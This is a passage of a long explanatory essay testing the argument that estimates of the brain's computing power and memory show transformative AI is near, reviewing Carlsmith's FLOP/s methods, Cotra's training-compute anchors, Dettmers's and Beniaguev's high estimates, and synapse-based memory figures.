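# Do estimates of the brain's computing power and memory show that transformative AI is near?

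## The argument from the brain to nearby transformative AI, and the terms it uses

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the human brain because it is the only thing known to do everything people do intellectually. Forecasters estimate how much computing power and memory the brain's work requires, then compare that with existing computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this kind, from the 1980s onward, predicting when machines would catch up. Some people who make the comparison now find that machines already have, and conclude that AI as capable as a person lacks only the right software and could arrive at any time.

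On this view, the present is a "singularity window", a period when the hardware is ready and human-level AI could arrive as soon as someone finds the software. The singularity is a supposed period in which AI improves itself, or technology in general, so fast that the future becomes hard to predict. Company heads now apply the term to the present. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, says the world is "in the foothills of the singularity", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

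### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The human brain does its work with a finite amount of computation and memory.
2. Researchers can estimate those amounts.
3. Existing computers have that much.
4. So hardware no longer prevents human-level AI.
5. Once the hardware suffices, the software follows soon.
6. Human-level AI would be transformative.

If all the premises hold, transformative AI is near. Premise 4 is an interim conclusion, and it rests on an unlisted assumption that a computer can do what the brain does at all. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a long study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) takes this for granted, as most scientists do, but notes that Roger Penrose, Hubert Dreyfus and others have argued against it. If they are right, the argument fails whatever the estimates of the brain's computing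 power and memory are.

Carlsmith takes "the brain's work" to mean cognitive tasks, each defined by what goes in and what should come out. One example is reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. Another is reading a paper submitted to the journal *Nature* and producing, within a week, a review as good as an average referee's. The definition does not require the machine to be conscious or to work anything like a brain inside.

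Premise 2 also doesn't require anyone to find the smallest computer that could do these tasks. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when you know of only one other bridge. If the old one has 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 are enough, though a clever engineer might manage with a tenth of that. The argument needs only a sufficient amount, so an estimate that is too high makes premise 3 harder to satisfy than necessary but does not otherwise weaken the case.

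### Operations, memory and powers of ten

The brain has roughly 10^11 neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections through which neurons pass signals to one another (Carlsmith, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, 2020). A neuron "fires" by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Some synapses have a stronger effect than others, and their strengths change with experience, which is one way the brain learns. The most common way to estimate the brain's computation is to count the spikes that reach synapses each second and assign some number of operations to each one.

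Powers of ten keep large numbers short. 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, or a million billion. Raising the exponent by one multiplies the number by ten, which is one "order of magnitude". Multiplying two powers of ten means adding their exponents. The notation can make large uncertainties look small, because 10^14 and 10^15 synapses look close even though the second number is ten times the first.

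For computers, the basic unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does each second. The rate and the total are easy to confuse because some writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and others use "FLOPs" for the total.

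Besides doing arithmetic, a computer needs enough memory, measured in bytes, to hold the system's information, and enough memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the processor can read or write each second. If the numbers don't fit in memory or don't reach the processor in time, the arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith gives the example of the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain without the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all its synapses. His program instead regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, using extra computation to make up for the lack of memory.

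Premise 3 therefore has to hold for operations, memory and bandwidth in the same machine. Carlsmith estimates only operations and assumes that everything else is in good supply. Carlsmith also warns that we can't tell from the estimate alone which actual computers would match a person.

### Running a system and training one

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large collections of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output. Developers set the parameters by training, which means running the network on many examples and adjusting the parameters a little each time. This report distinguishes running compute, the FLOP/s needed to operate the finished system at human speed, from training compute, the total FLOP needed to produce it.

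Training a network can take far more computation than running it once. ResNet-152, an image classifier, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image, but training it took about 10^19 FLOP, a billion times as much. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero played about five million games against itself during training.

A small calculation shows how the two costs would compare for a brain. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, and that is a figure for running. Now suppose that a person "trains" from birth to about thirty. Thirty years is close to 10^9 seconds, so the total is

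10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) does the same calculation, using 32 years, as one of several ways to guess how much computation training a transformative AI might take. Cotra doubts that so little would be enough. If it were, a single computer with the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s would need thirty years to complete the training. To finish in eleven days, a developer would need about a thousand such computers working in parallel.

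So premise 4 does not follow from premise 3. A machine can be large enough to run a human-level system but far too small to train one, in which case hardware still prevents human-level AI. Training also blurs the distinction between hardware and software that premise 5 depends on. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write. So even if "only the software is missing", the reason may be that nobody has yet used enough hardware to train it.

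### Hardware suffices, AI is possible now, AI is near

People often fail to distinguish three claims: that existing hardware is enough for human-level AI, that human-level AI is possible now, and that it is near.

The claim that the hardware suffices means only that an existing computer could run the right program at human speed if someone had it. A person can firmly believe this and still expect a wait for transformative AI. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) makes about as strong a hardware claim as any, giving a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AI with the scientific ability of the mathematician John von Neumann. But the estimate assumes that the builder already knows how to make such an AI and has had a few years to make it efficient, and the essay expresses confidence that getting there will take important new ideas.

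For human-level AI to be possible *now*, people must be able to produce the program with the machines, data, money and knowledge they have today. No estimate of the brain's FLOP/s can show that they are able to, so the argument needs a separate premise. The essay *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* lists four possible obstacles to superintelligence: too little data, inadequate hardware, algorithms too complicated for people to code, and missing theoretical insight. Matching the brain's running compute and memory addresses part of the hardware obstacle and none of the others.

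Even if human-level AI is possible now, it may not be near. The materials for a hot-air balloon, cloth, paper and fire, had been around for centuries before the Montgolfier brothers flew one in 1783, but nobody had thought of it. To get from "possible" to "near", the argument needs a further premise about how quickly people discover what is possible, and premise 5 is that premise. Moravec defended it by calling computer power "the pacing factor for AI". According to the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015), Kurzweil expected brain-like computing power by 2020 and strong AI by 2030, which leaves ten years for the software. Grace (2015) describes two starker possibilities. The brain may run on easy ideas, so that human-level AI arrives "then and there" once a large project can afford the hardware, or having enough hardware for a brain may be basically irrelevant.

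Human-level AI could also be near without being possible today, because both hardware and methods keep improving. Much of the present case for short timelines relies on this improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, compared with the 2050s in Cotra's report. It attributes most of the change to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less compute. Cotra had assumed that such progress would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual gain was closer to threefold. This changed the forecast without requiring a new estimate of the brain's computing power, so someone can reject the argument from the brain and still think its conclusion is right.

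### Human-level and transformative

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do the intellectual work people can do, about as well as they do it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that "human" doesn't specify which people to compare the AI with, which tasks to count or what resources to allow. This vagueness is tolerable in a forecast measured in decades, but it matters more when people argue over whether AGI has already arrived.

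Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI by its effects on the world, as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra put a number on this in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence*, where she described AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, roughly the increase from 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution to 1% after it. AI that led only to a useful product, or even a very profitable industry, would fall well short of this.

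Premise 6 links human-level AI to transformative AI, but either could exist without the other. The simplest reason why human-level AI might not be transformative is price. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) takes a person's work to cost very roughly $100 an hour, and calculates that hardware lasting three years would match that if it cost $2.6 million to buy. A system that needed a hundred times as much hardware would cost about $10,000 an hour, and hardly anyone would use it in place of a person, even if it were just as able. Karnofsky's detailed definition gives three descriptions, any one of which is enough to make AI transformative. The one about jobs requires AI to be able to do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or that earn over half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to employ people. Price already matters in judging what current systems can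 do. The philosopher Toby Ord drew on a chart that the testing organisation METR published for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, in which the performance of AI agents rises with the money spent on each task, so a claim that AI can do a job is incomplete unless it includes the cost.

Other factors may also slow economic transformation. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) offers an economic model to explain why AI has so far transformed the economy relatively little, even as it begins to match or exceed people in many domains. Part of the explanation is that current systems are still fairly poor at coordinating. This is weaker evidence against premise 6 than it looks, because people can coordinate, so a system that can't isn't yet fully human-level. The economic effects of fully human-level AI are less settled. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys economists' growth models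 and finds outcomes ranging from explosive growth to growth held back by bottlenecks, depending on the modeller's assumptions. Premise 6 seems likely to hold eventually if costs keep falling, but the delay could add years to a forecast.

But AI could transform society while lacking many human abilities. Karnofsky imagines systems that speed up technological progress as much as the industrial revolution did by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments, while remaining poor at much else. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further, calling the exact threshold of human parity moot and predicting that systems quite unlike a person will transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months. If a narrower system can transform society, it may need less computing power than a whole brain, and a forecast based on when hardware will match the brain could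 put transformative AI too late.

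## How much computing power it takes to match the brain

Premise 2 of the argument is that researchers can estimate how much computation it takes to do what the brain does. Carlsmith reviewed estimates running from about 10^12 operations a second to 10^43, the rate needed to follow the random behaviour of single molecules. Most of that gap comes from how much biological detail each researcher chose to include, and the rest comes from what nobody yet knows about the brain.

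Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and used four methods to estimate the computing power needed to match the brain. These start from a count of the brain's signals, parts of the brain whose work machines can already imitate, the brain's energy supply, and the rate at which it moves information. Carlsmith gives the most weight to the count of signals and uses the other methods mainly as checks on it.

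### Counting signals

Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method. It assumes that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's work only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A program that reproduced every cell's signalling could then leave out the rest of the cells' chemistry.

Most of the signals in question are spikes arriving at synapses, so the calculation begins with how many arrive each second:

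10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second.

The firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Several used 100 spikes a second, and Kurzweil in 1999 assumed 200 calculations a second for every connection. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for them all to do so. Carlsmith relies on an energy budget that the neuroscientist Peter Lennie published in 2003, which gives an average of 0.16 spikes a second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Direct recordings often give higher rates, perhaps because electrodes tend to miss cells that rarely fire.

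The next step is to decide how much arithmetic each spike needs. At the low end, Carlsmith allows one FLOP. A spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent that by adding one number to another. The numbers can be crude, because most estimates of how finely a synapse stores its strength come to about five bits or fewer. At the high end, Carlsmith allows 100 FLOP. That covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who budgeted 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for complications. The total is then

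10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

A program also has to work out when each neuron fires. It may have to check every neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived, and many simulations use a thousand steps a second or more. The computing power this takes may therefore not be negligible, even though there are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. The amount depends on how detailed the neuron model must be.

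| Model of a neuron | Arithmetic per neuron | Cost for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The simple on-off rule common in AI networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 FLOP/s |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 FLOP/s |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks ions crossing the cell's membrane | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 FLOP/s |
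| A seven-layer neural network trained to imitate one cortical neuron | 10^7 FLOP every millisecond | 10^21 FLOP/s |

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 covers the first three rows. His best guess is that the classic Hodgkin–Huxley model contains more detail than the brain's tasks require, and many of the experts agreed. The last row comes from the study that gives the best experimental support for much higher figures, and its result is discussed separately below.

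Learning requires further computation. Training an AI network by gradient descent, the usual method, takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as running it. Some of the changes in the brain are too rare to add much. In one study of adult mice, only 3% to 5% of the tiny spines that carry synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would probably cover learning too. This is one of the less certain parts of the estimate, because neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain learns.

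Besides sending spikes, neurons signal by releasing chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue. Other brain cells, called glia, respond to neurons and influence them. These processes can have large effects on behaviour without taking much computation to model. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a packet of one such chemical, which then acts on a whole population of cells. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, they would only about double the total.

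Carlsmith's assumption that a synapse requires no computation while no spike is arriving matters more than any of these additions. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Some researchers build simulations that way, but others update synapses only when something happens at them, which suggests that the extra computation is avoidable.

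### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

Another approach, the functional method, starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can do. Researchers measure how much computing power the machine uses and scale that figure up to the whole brain. They don't need to estimate how much computation a spike represents.

Moravec applied it to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Moravec had worked on robot vision, where detecting an edge or a movement in one patch of an image took around 100 calculations, and he allowed each fibre ten of these detections a second:

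10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second.

The brain is a thousand to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether you compare neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Scaling up the retina's computation by those factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

Biologists have since found that the retina does more than Moravec allowed for. It anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in light, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the retina's output spikes. If matching the retina takes as much computation as running those networks, the retina alone requires 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s, and the brain requires 10^16 to 10^20.

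Estimates for the brain based on the retina, a small and unusually well-understood organ, therefore differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. Much of the difference probably comes from the task each researcher chose for the machine. Moravec wanted useful information about edges and movement, while the later researchers wanted the exact pattern of spikes. The later researchers' networks may also be bigger than necessary. Carlsmith points out that programs that identify objects in photographs process much larger images and do a much harder job, yet use about as much computation as one of these networks uses to predict the output of 2,500 retinal cells.

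Those programs provide a second version of the functional method. An image classifier called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP to label a picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their pace takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. People still recognise things more reliably than the classifier, so Carlsmith's middle estimate multiplies this figure by 100, to 10^12 FLOP/s. For this estimate, Carlsmith also assumes that labelling pictures occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by those fractions gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

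Those percentages are guesses, and it isn't clear that a right percentage exists. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. The visual cortex also tracks the animal's own movements, fills in missing parts of a moving image, and keeps learning while it works. A classifier does only one of these intermingled jobs, so the computing power it uses is a poor guide to how much the others need. Carlsmith therefore takes the result only as weak evidence that the mechanistic range is not far too low, and it seems to support little more than that.

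### The brain's energy as a ceiling

The limit method tries to find a number that the brain's computation can't exceed. It uses a principle named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing information. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and erasing it leaves one. The computer has become more orderly, so its surroundings must become more disorderly by at least as much, and they do so by taking in heat. The minimum heat per erased bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.693. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, that comes to

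1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. Dividing one by the other gives the largest number of bits it could erase:

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

Converting this limit on erasures into a limit on FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An ordinary 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases at least eight bits. A perfectly efficient computer that erased only eight bits per operation could do about 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's power. Today's multiplication circuits erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

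The brain may not work in anything like FLOP. In principle, a computer can keep enough information to run each step backwards, so that it erases almost nothing, however much it computes. Landauer's principle limits computation only through the energy needed to erase information, so it would put hardly any limit on a brain that worked this way.

Carlsmith's better argument is that the brain uses far more energy per operation than the minimum needed to erase a bit. One spike in the cortex releases more than a billion times that minimum. Even a single molecule of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, releases about 25 times kT. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do anything as useful as one FLOP. On that assumption, fewer than 2 × 10^19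 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

This makes a requirement above 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s hard to believe. But the conclusion rests mostly on what engineers and physicists know about warm, noisy systems that use a lot of energy, and only a little on Landauer's principle. A few experts thought some brain processes might be more efficient than they look, so Carlsmith doesn't treat the limit as certain.

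### Judging computation by communication

The fourth method is to guess how much the brain computes from how much information it moves, if researchers can measure that. This may work because processors are useless unless information reaches them. A sensible designer wouldn't build a machine with far more computing power than its communication could supply, and evolution presumably didn't either.

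AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers using a benchmark that measures how quickly a machine can move along the links of a large network. It counted each spike at a synapse as one move and estimated that the brain makes about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 moves a second. The supercomputers it examined performed 500 to 600 FLOP for every move. If the same ratio held for the brain, its computing power would be equivalent to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

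Christiano's version gives a lower answer. It compares the brain with the V100, an Nvidia AI chip that performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. By Christiano's rough figures, the chip moves information about ten times as fast as the brain over short distances and 300 times as fast over long ones. If the brain compares no better with the chip in computation than in communication, 10^14 FLOP/s should be more than enough to match it. But the brain compares much better on memory and energy use, and there is no obvious reason to base the guess on communication alone. The ratio of computation to communication has also changed as computers have developed, so the brain need not have the same ratio as the V100. Carlsmith didn't check these figures closely and gives them little weight.

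### What Carlsmith concludes

From all this, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s, the figure used earlier, would more likely than not be enough for a machine with the right software to match the brain at its tasks. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%.

People often quote the first figure without the second, or drop the words "more likely than not". Together, the two statements allow nearly a 50% chance that 10^15 is too little, and the true requirement could then be a thousand or a hundred thousand times higher. The probabilities are also one person's judgement. Carlsmith trained in philosophy, describes the figures as back-of-the-envelope, and warns that the choice of experts probably favoured people sympathetic to lower numbers. They are still the most careful estimates of their kind, and replacing them with a single confident number, high or low, would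 be a mistake.

As with the bricks in Carlsmith's bridge, an amount of computing power can be enough to match the brain and still be more than the minimum, the smallest amount with which any program could do the job. None of the four methods can find that minimum, because each covers only one or two ways of doing the job and can't rule out another that needs less computing power. If 10^15 is enough, the minimum might be 10^14, or 10^11.

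"Equivalent to the brain" is ambiguous, because it can mean that a machine works like a brain or only that it gets the same results. The same problem arises if someone asks how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to. One could count the bricks in a brick bridge built to the same plan, or in one that carries the same traffic, but the steel bridge itself contains no hidden number of bricks. The brain likewise contains no hidden number of FLOP/s, so a statement such as "the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s" has no clear meaning until the speaker explains which kind of equivalence they mean.

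The difference can be huge even for a machine that people understand completely. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Suppose researchers who didn't know how chips work applied the mechanistic method to it and allowed one FLOP per transistor per tick. They would estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual 10^14, because they had counted the transistors without knowing what they were for.

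### The case for 10^21

Dettmers thinks figures like Carlsmith's are far too low. In a 2015 essay, he argues that the brain's computing power is so great that a singularity this century is unlikely. In his view, Kurzweil's estimate relied on outdated neuroscience that treated a neuron as simply adding up spikes. Newer experiments had shown that dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its signals, can process those signals before they reach the cell body. Other work had shown that neurons can learn without firing, and that they switch genes on and off as they process information.

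Part of this argument is weak. Dettmers says that knowledge of neuroscience doubles about every year, and calculates that in 2005 Kurzweil had less than 0.1% of the present total. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show that the new knowledge raises the estimate. For example, the discovery that neurons fire much less often than Kurzweil assumed lowers it.

The point about dendrites is more serious. A dendrite can produce small spikes of its own, and these can spread to neighbouring branches and help the whole neuron to fire. Dettmers compares a single neuron to a small convolutional network, a kind of AI network widely used to process images. His calculation for the whole brain multiplies together

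- 8.6 × 10^10 neurons,
- 200 time steps per second,
- 10,000 synapses per neuron,
- 250 dendrite branches per neuron,
- 5 recent time steps for the synapses, whose effects linger, and
- 5 recent time steps for the branches, for the same reason.

The product is about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dettmers regards even this as a lower bound, because it leaves out the work of proteins and genes.

The problem with multiplying synapses by branches is that it assumes the program does a separate operation, at every time step, for every possible pairing of a synapse with a branch, which is 2.5 million pairings per neuron. But each synapse sits on only one branch. A program could add up the signals arriving on each branch, work out what the branch does with the total, and pass the result towards the cell body. The amount of computation would then depend on the number of synapses plus the number of branches,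 or 10,250, which is about 250 times less.

The two factors of five have a similar problem, because a program doesn't need to go back over five earlier moments for every synapse and branch. It can keep a running value that fades with time and update it at each step. Most synapses are also silent at most steps, so a well-designed program could skip them and cut the computation by perhaps another factor of ten. Together, these changes reduce the figure by a factor of roughly 50,000.

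The corrected calculation shows that dendrites can do everything Dettmers describes without pushing the total to 10^21. It doesn't prove that the brain's work takes 50,000 times less computing power than Dettmers thought, because it still leaves out learning and the cell's internal chemistry, and either could take a lot of computing power.

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic and was then another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, gave Carlsmith a more general version of the point. A simple model of a neuron with 1,000 inputs adds them up and applies one further rule to decide whether the neuron fires. If each addition takes 1 FLOP and the rule takes 10, the model needs 1,010 FLOP. A more complex model gives the neuron ten dendrite branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own rule before passing on the result. This model can do more interesting things but needs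 only 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites branch like a tree, there can't be more branches than inputs, so under these assumptions the branches can increase the computation by a factor of at most about eleven.

Carlsmith acknowledges a gap in the argument. It compares two models that both do a calculation for every input at every time step, but Carlsmith's own estimate counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives. If a program had to recalculate hundreds of dendritic branches every millisecond, that estimate could rise by a factor of 100 or more. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was unconvinced by the argument. Carlsmith regards dendrites as probably the largest source of doubt about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

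### A neuron that takes a deep network to imitate

The best evidence for a very high figure comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, and it doesn't depend on Dettmers's multiplication. They trained artificial neural networks to predict how a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron would respond to the signals it received. They needed a seven-layer network to do this accurately. Running that network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, so imitating 10^11 neurons this way would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

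They also found that one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, made the neuron so hard to imitate. When they removed its effects, a small network with a single hidden layer was enough to match the neuron's behavior. This gives other researchers a specific mechanism to investigate.

There are several reasons to doubt the figure of 2 × 10^21. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might suffice, and called their result an upper bound on the neuron's complexity. Their network predicted the neuron's voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond, which may be more precision than the brain uses. The neuron was also a computer model, and nobody knows exactly how well such models match living neurons. Finally, about 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, where the most common type has comparatively few synapses. Treating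 them all as complex cortical neurons overestimates the computation required, though correcting for this would lower the total by only about a factor of five.

A more basic objection is that something can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, but a hurricane can't be used to run calculations. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a test that would avoid this problem by teaching a single living neuron to do something their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron could learn the task, the case for very high estimates of the brain's computing power would be much stronger. Christiano was very sceptical that this would work.

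### The case for less than 10^13

The V100 example suggests how a count of synapses might be too high, and there are signs that the count also includes a good deal of duplication. Single neurons are unreliable, and the brain seems to deal with this by having many of them represent the same thing. Researchers have found that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. A digital computer doesn't have this problem, so it might store the ten variables instead of simulating the thousands of neurons. Carlsmith thought this could lower the estimate a great deal and put the question at the top of the list for further research.

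Some of what small neural circuits do can be computed much more simply. About thirty neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythm that moves its muscles. Their membranes and synapses interact in complicated ways that neuroscientists have spent years working out. A sine function can produce a regular rhythm in a single line of code, though the crab's circuit also moves smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models of it can't do. In locusts, the dendrites and cell body of one neuron that helps the animal avoid collisions appear to multiply and take logarithms. A computer can do both operations directly, without reproducing the intricate biology.

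The brain also evolved under restrictions that don't apply to engineers. It had to fit into a skull, run on 20 watts, develop from what earlier animals already had, and be made of slow, unreliable cells that grow from the inside. Some of its complexity may exist only to cope with those restrictions.

Human learning is also general enough that people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing in their evolutionary past resembled it. The brain's learning method must therefore rely on very broad patterns, such as that things are made of parts or that what happened before tends to happen again. It is hard to see why such a general method would need trillions of specialized molecular mechanisms. This is more an intuition than an argument, though, and a simple learning method can still produce knowledge that takes a lot of memory and computation to store and use.

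Removing whole regions of the brain probably wouldn't save much computing power. A few people are born without a cerebellum, and some reports describe their intelligence as only mildly affected. But the cerebellum makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy, and tasks that require fine hand control, such as surgery, may well depend on it.

Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower estimates more persuasive than those for higher ones. They do fit the question better, because one method that works with little computing power is enough to show that a lot isn't required. Showing that a lot is required would mean ruling out every method that uses less, which no amount of detail about how neurons work can do.

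### Disagreements about biology and about what the task needs

Some of the disputes are about biological facts that better instruments could settle, such as how often neurons fire, how many synapses there are, what dendrites do in a living animal and how synapses change during learning. Nobody can yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so nobody knows what patterns of input a neuron normally receives. Even a complete wiring diagram leaves a lot unexplained. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and a lack of computing power was not the main reason.

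Other disputes would continue even if biologists knew everything about the neuron, because they are about how much of the biology a machine must copy. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in your head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a computer does it with one FLOP. Someone could accept all of Dettmers's claims about dendrites, proteins and genes and still think that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for intellectual work. Most of the evidence on this comes from building machines and seeing which tasks they can do. Artificial networks already do complex things with units far simpler than any living neuron, which shows that simple units are useful, but not that they could replace the brain's units one for one.

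Carlsmith noticed that experts tend to differ in what they think needs proof. Some start with a simple model that has had some success and want proof that it leaves out anything important, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and want proof that a detail can safely be ignored. Neither group has enough evidence to convince the other, so an expert's estimate may depend as much on this starting point as on facts about the brain.

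How much detail is necessary also depends on the goal. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces a brain's internal causes as well as its outputs, and say that it remains unresolved which biological details such a model needs. High estimates are much easier to defend when the goal is emulation, such as copying a particular person's brain. Most participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation favoured a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons, at about 10^18 FLOP/s, and a model that includes the cell's chemistry, at about 10^25. Transformative AI would only have to do the same work as a brain, so the lower estimates are the relevant ones for the argument that it is near.

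## How much memory it takes, and how fast it must be read

Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough covers only arithmetic. A computer doing a person's work must also store what the person knows and get it to the processor in time. Estimates of the memory this takes run from about a hundred megabytes to several petabytes, a range of more than seven orders of magnitude. (A byte is eight bits. A megabyte is 10^6 bytes, a gigabyte 10^9, a terabyte 10^12 and a petabyte 10^15.) They differ largely because some people estimate the brain's storage capacity, while others estimate how much a person has learned.

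### Counting synapses

The usual estimate treats the strength of each synapse as one stored number. If each number takes a byte, then

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 to 10^15 bytes,

or 100 to 1,000 terabytes.

One byte can distinguish 256 strengths, which is probably more than a synapse has. In 2015, Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured synapses in a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps to form memories. They looked for pairs of synapses that one neuron's fibre had formed on the same dendrite of another neuron. Both synapses in such a pair have received the same signals, so a difference in their sizes shows how imprecisely the brain sets them. The two synapses in a pair were nearly the same size, although sizes across the block varied about 60-fold. From this, they calculated that there were about 26 distinguishable sizes. Recording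 which of the 26 sizes a synapse has takes log2(26) bits, or about 4.7.

Larger synapses seem to be stronger. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, which combined electrical recordings from slices of mouse cortex with electron microscopy and found that size reliably predicts strength. If each human synapse holds 4.7 bits, the total is 59 to 590 terabytes, so using the measured 4.7 bits instead of a full byte changes the estimate little. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* (2015) gives a somewhat lower range of 10 to 100 terabytes.

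A list of synapse strengths is useless without a record of which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits, eight times as many as storing the strength, though shorter addresses would be enough for neurons that are close together. The brain doesn't need to store addresses, because its fibres physically connect the neurons. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) estimates that a complete human wiring diagram would take up 1 to 10 petabytes.

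A running simulation must also store quantities that change from moment to moment, such as each neuron's voltage. Schons, a lead author of the 2025 brain emulation report, allows 1 to 100 kilobytes (thousands of bytes) for each neuron and its synapses. Multiplying this range by the number of neurons gives the worm and fly figures below. The mouse and human figures come from the report's website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*).

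| Animal | Neurons | Memory to run a model of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.3 to 30 megabytes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.14 to 14 gigabytes |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 to 2 terabytes |
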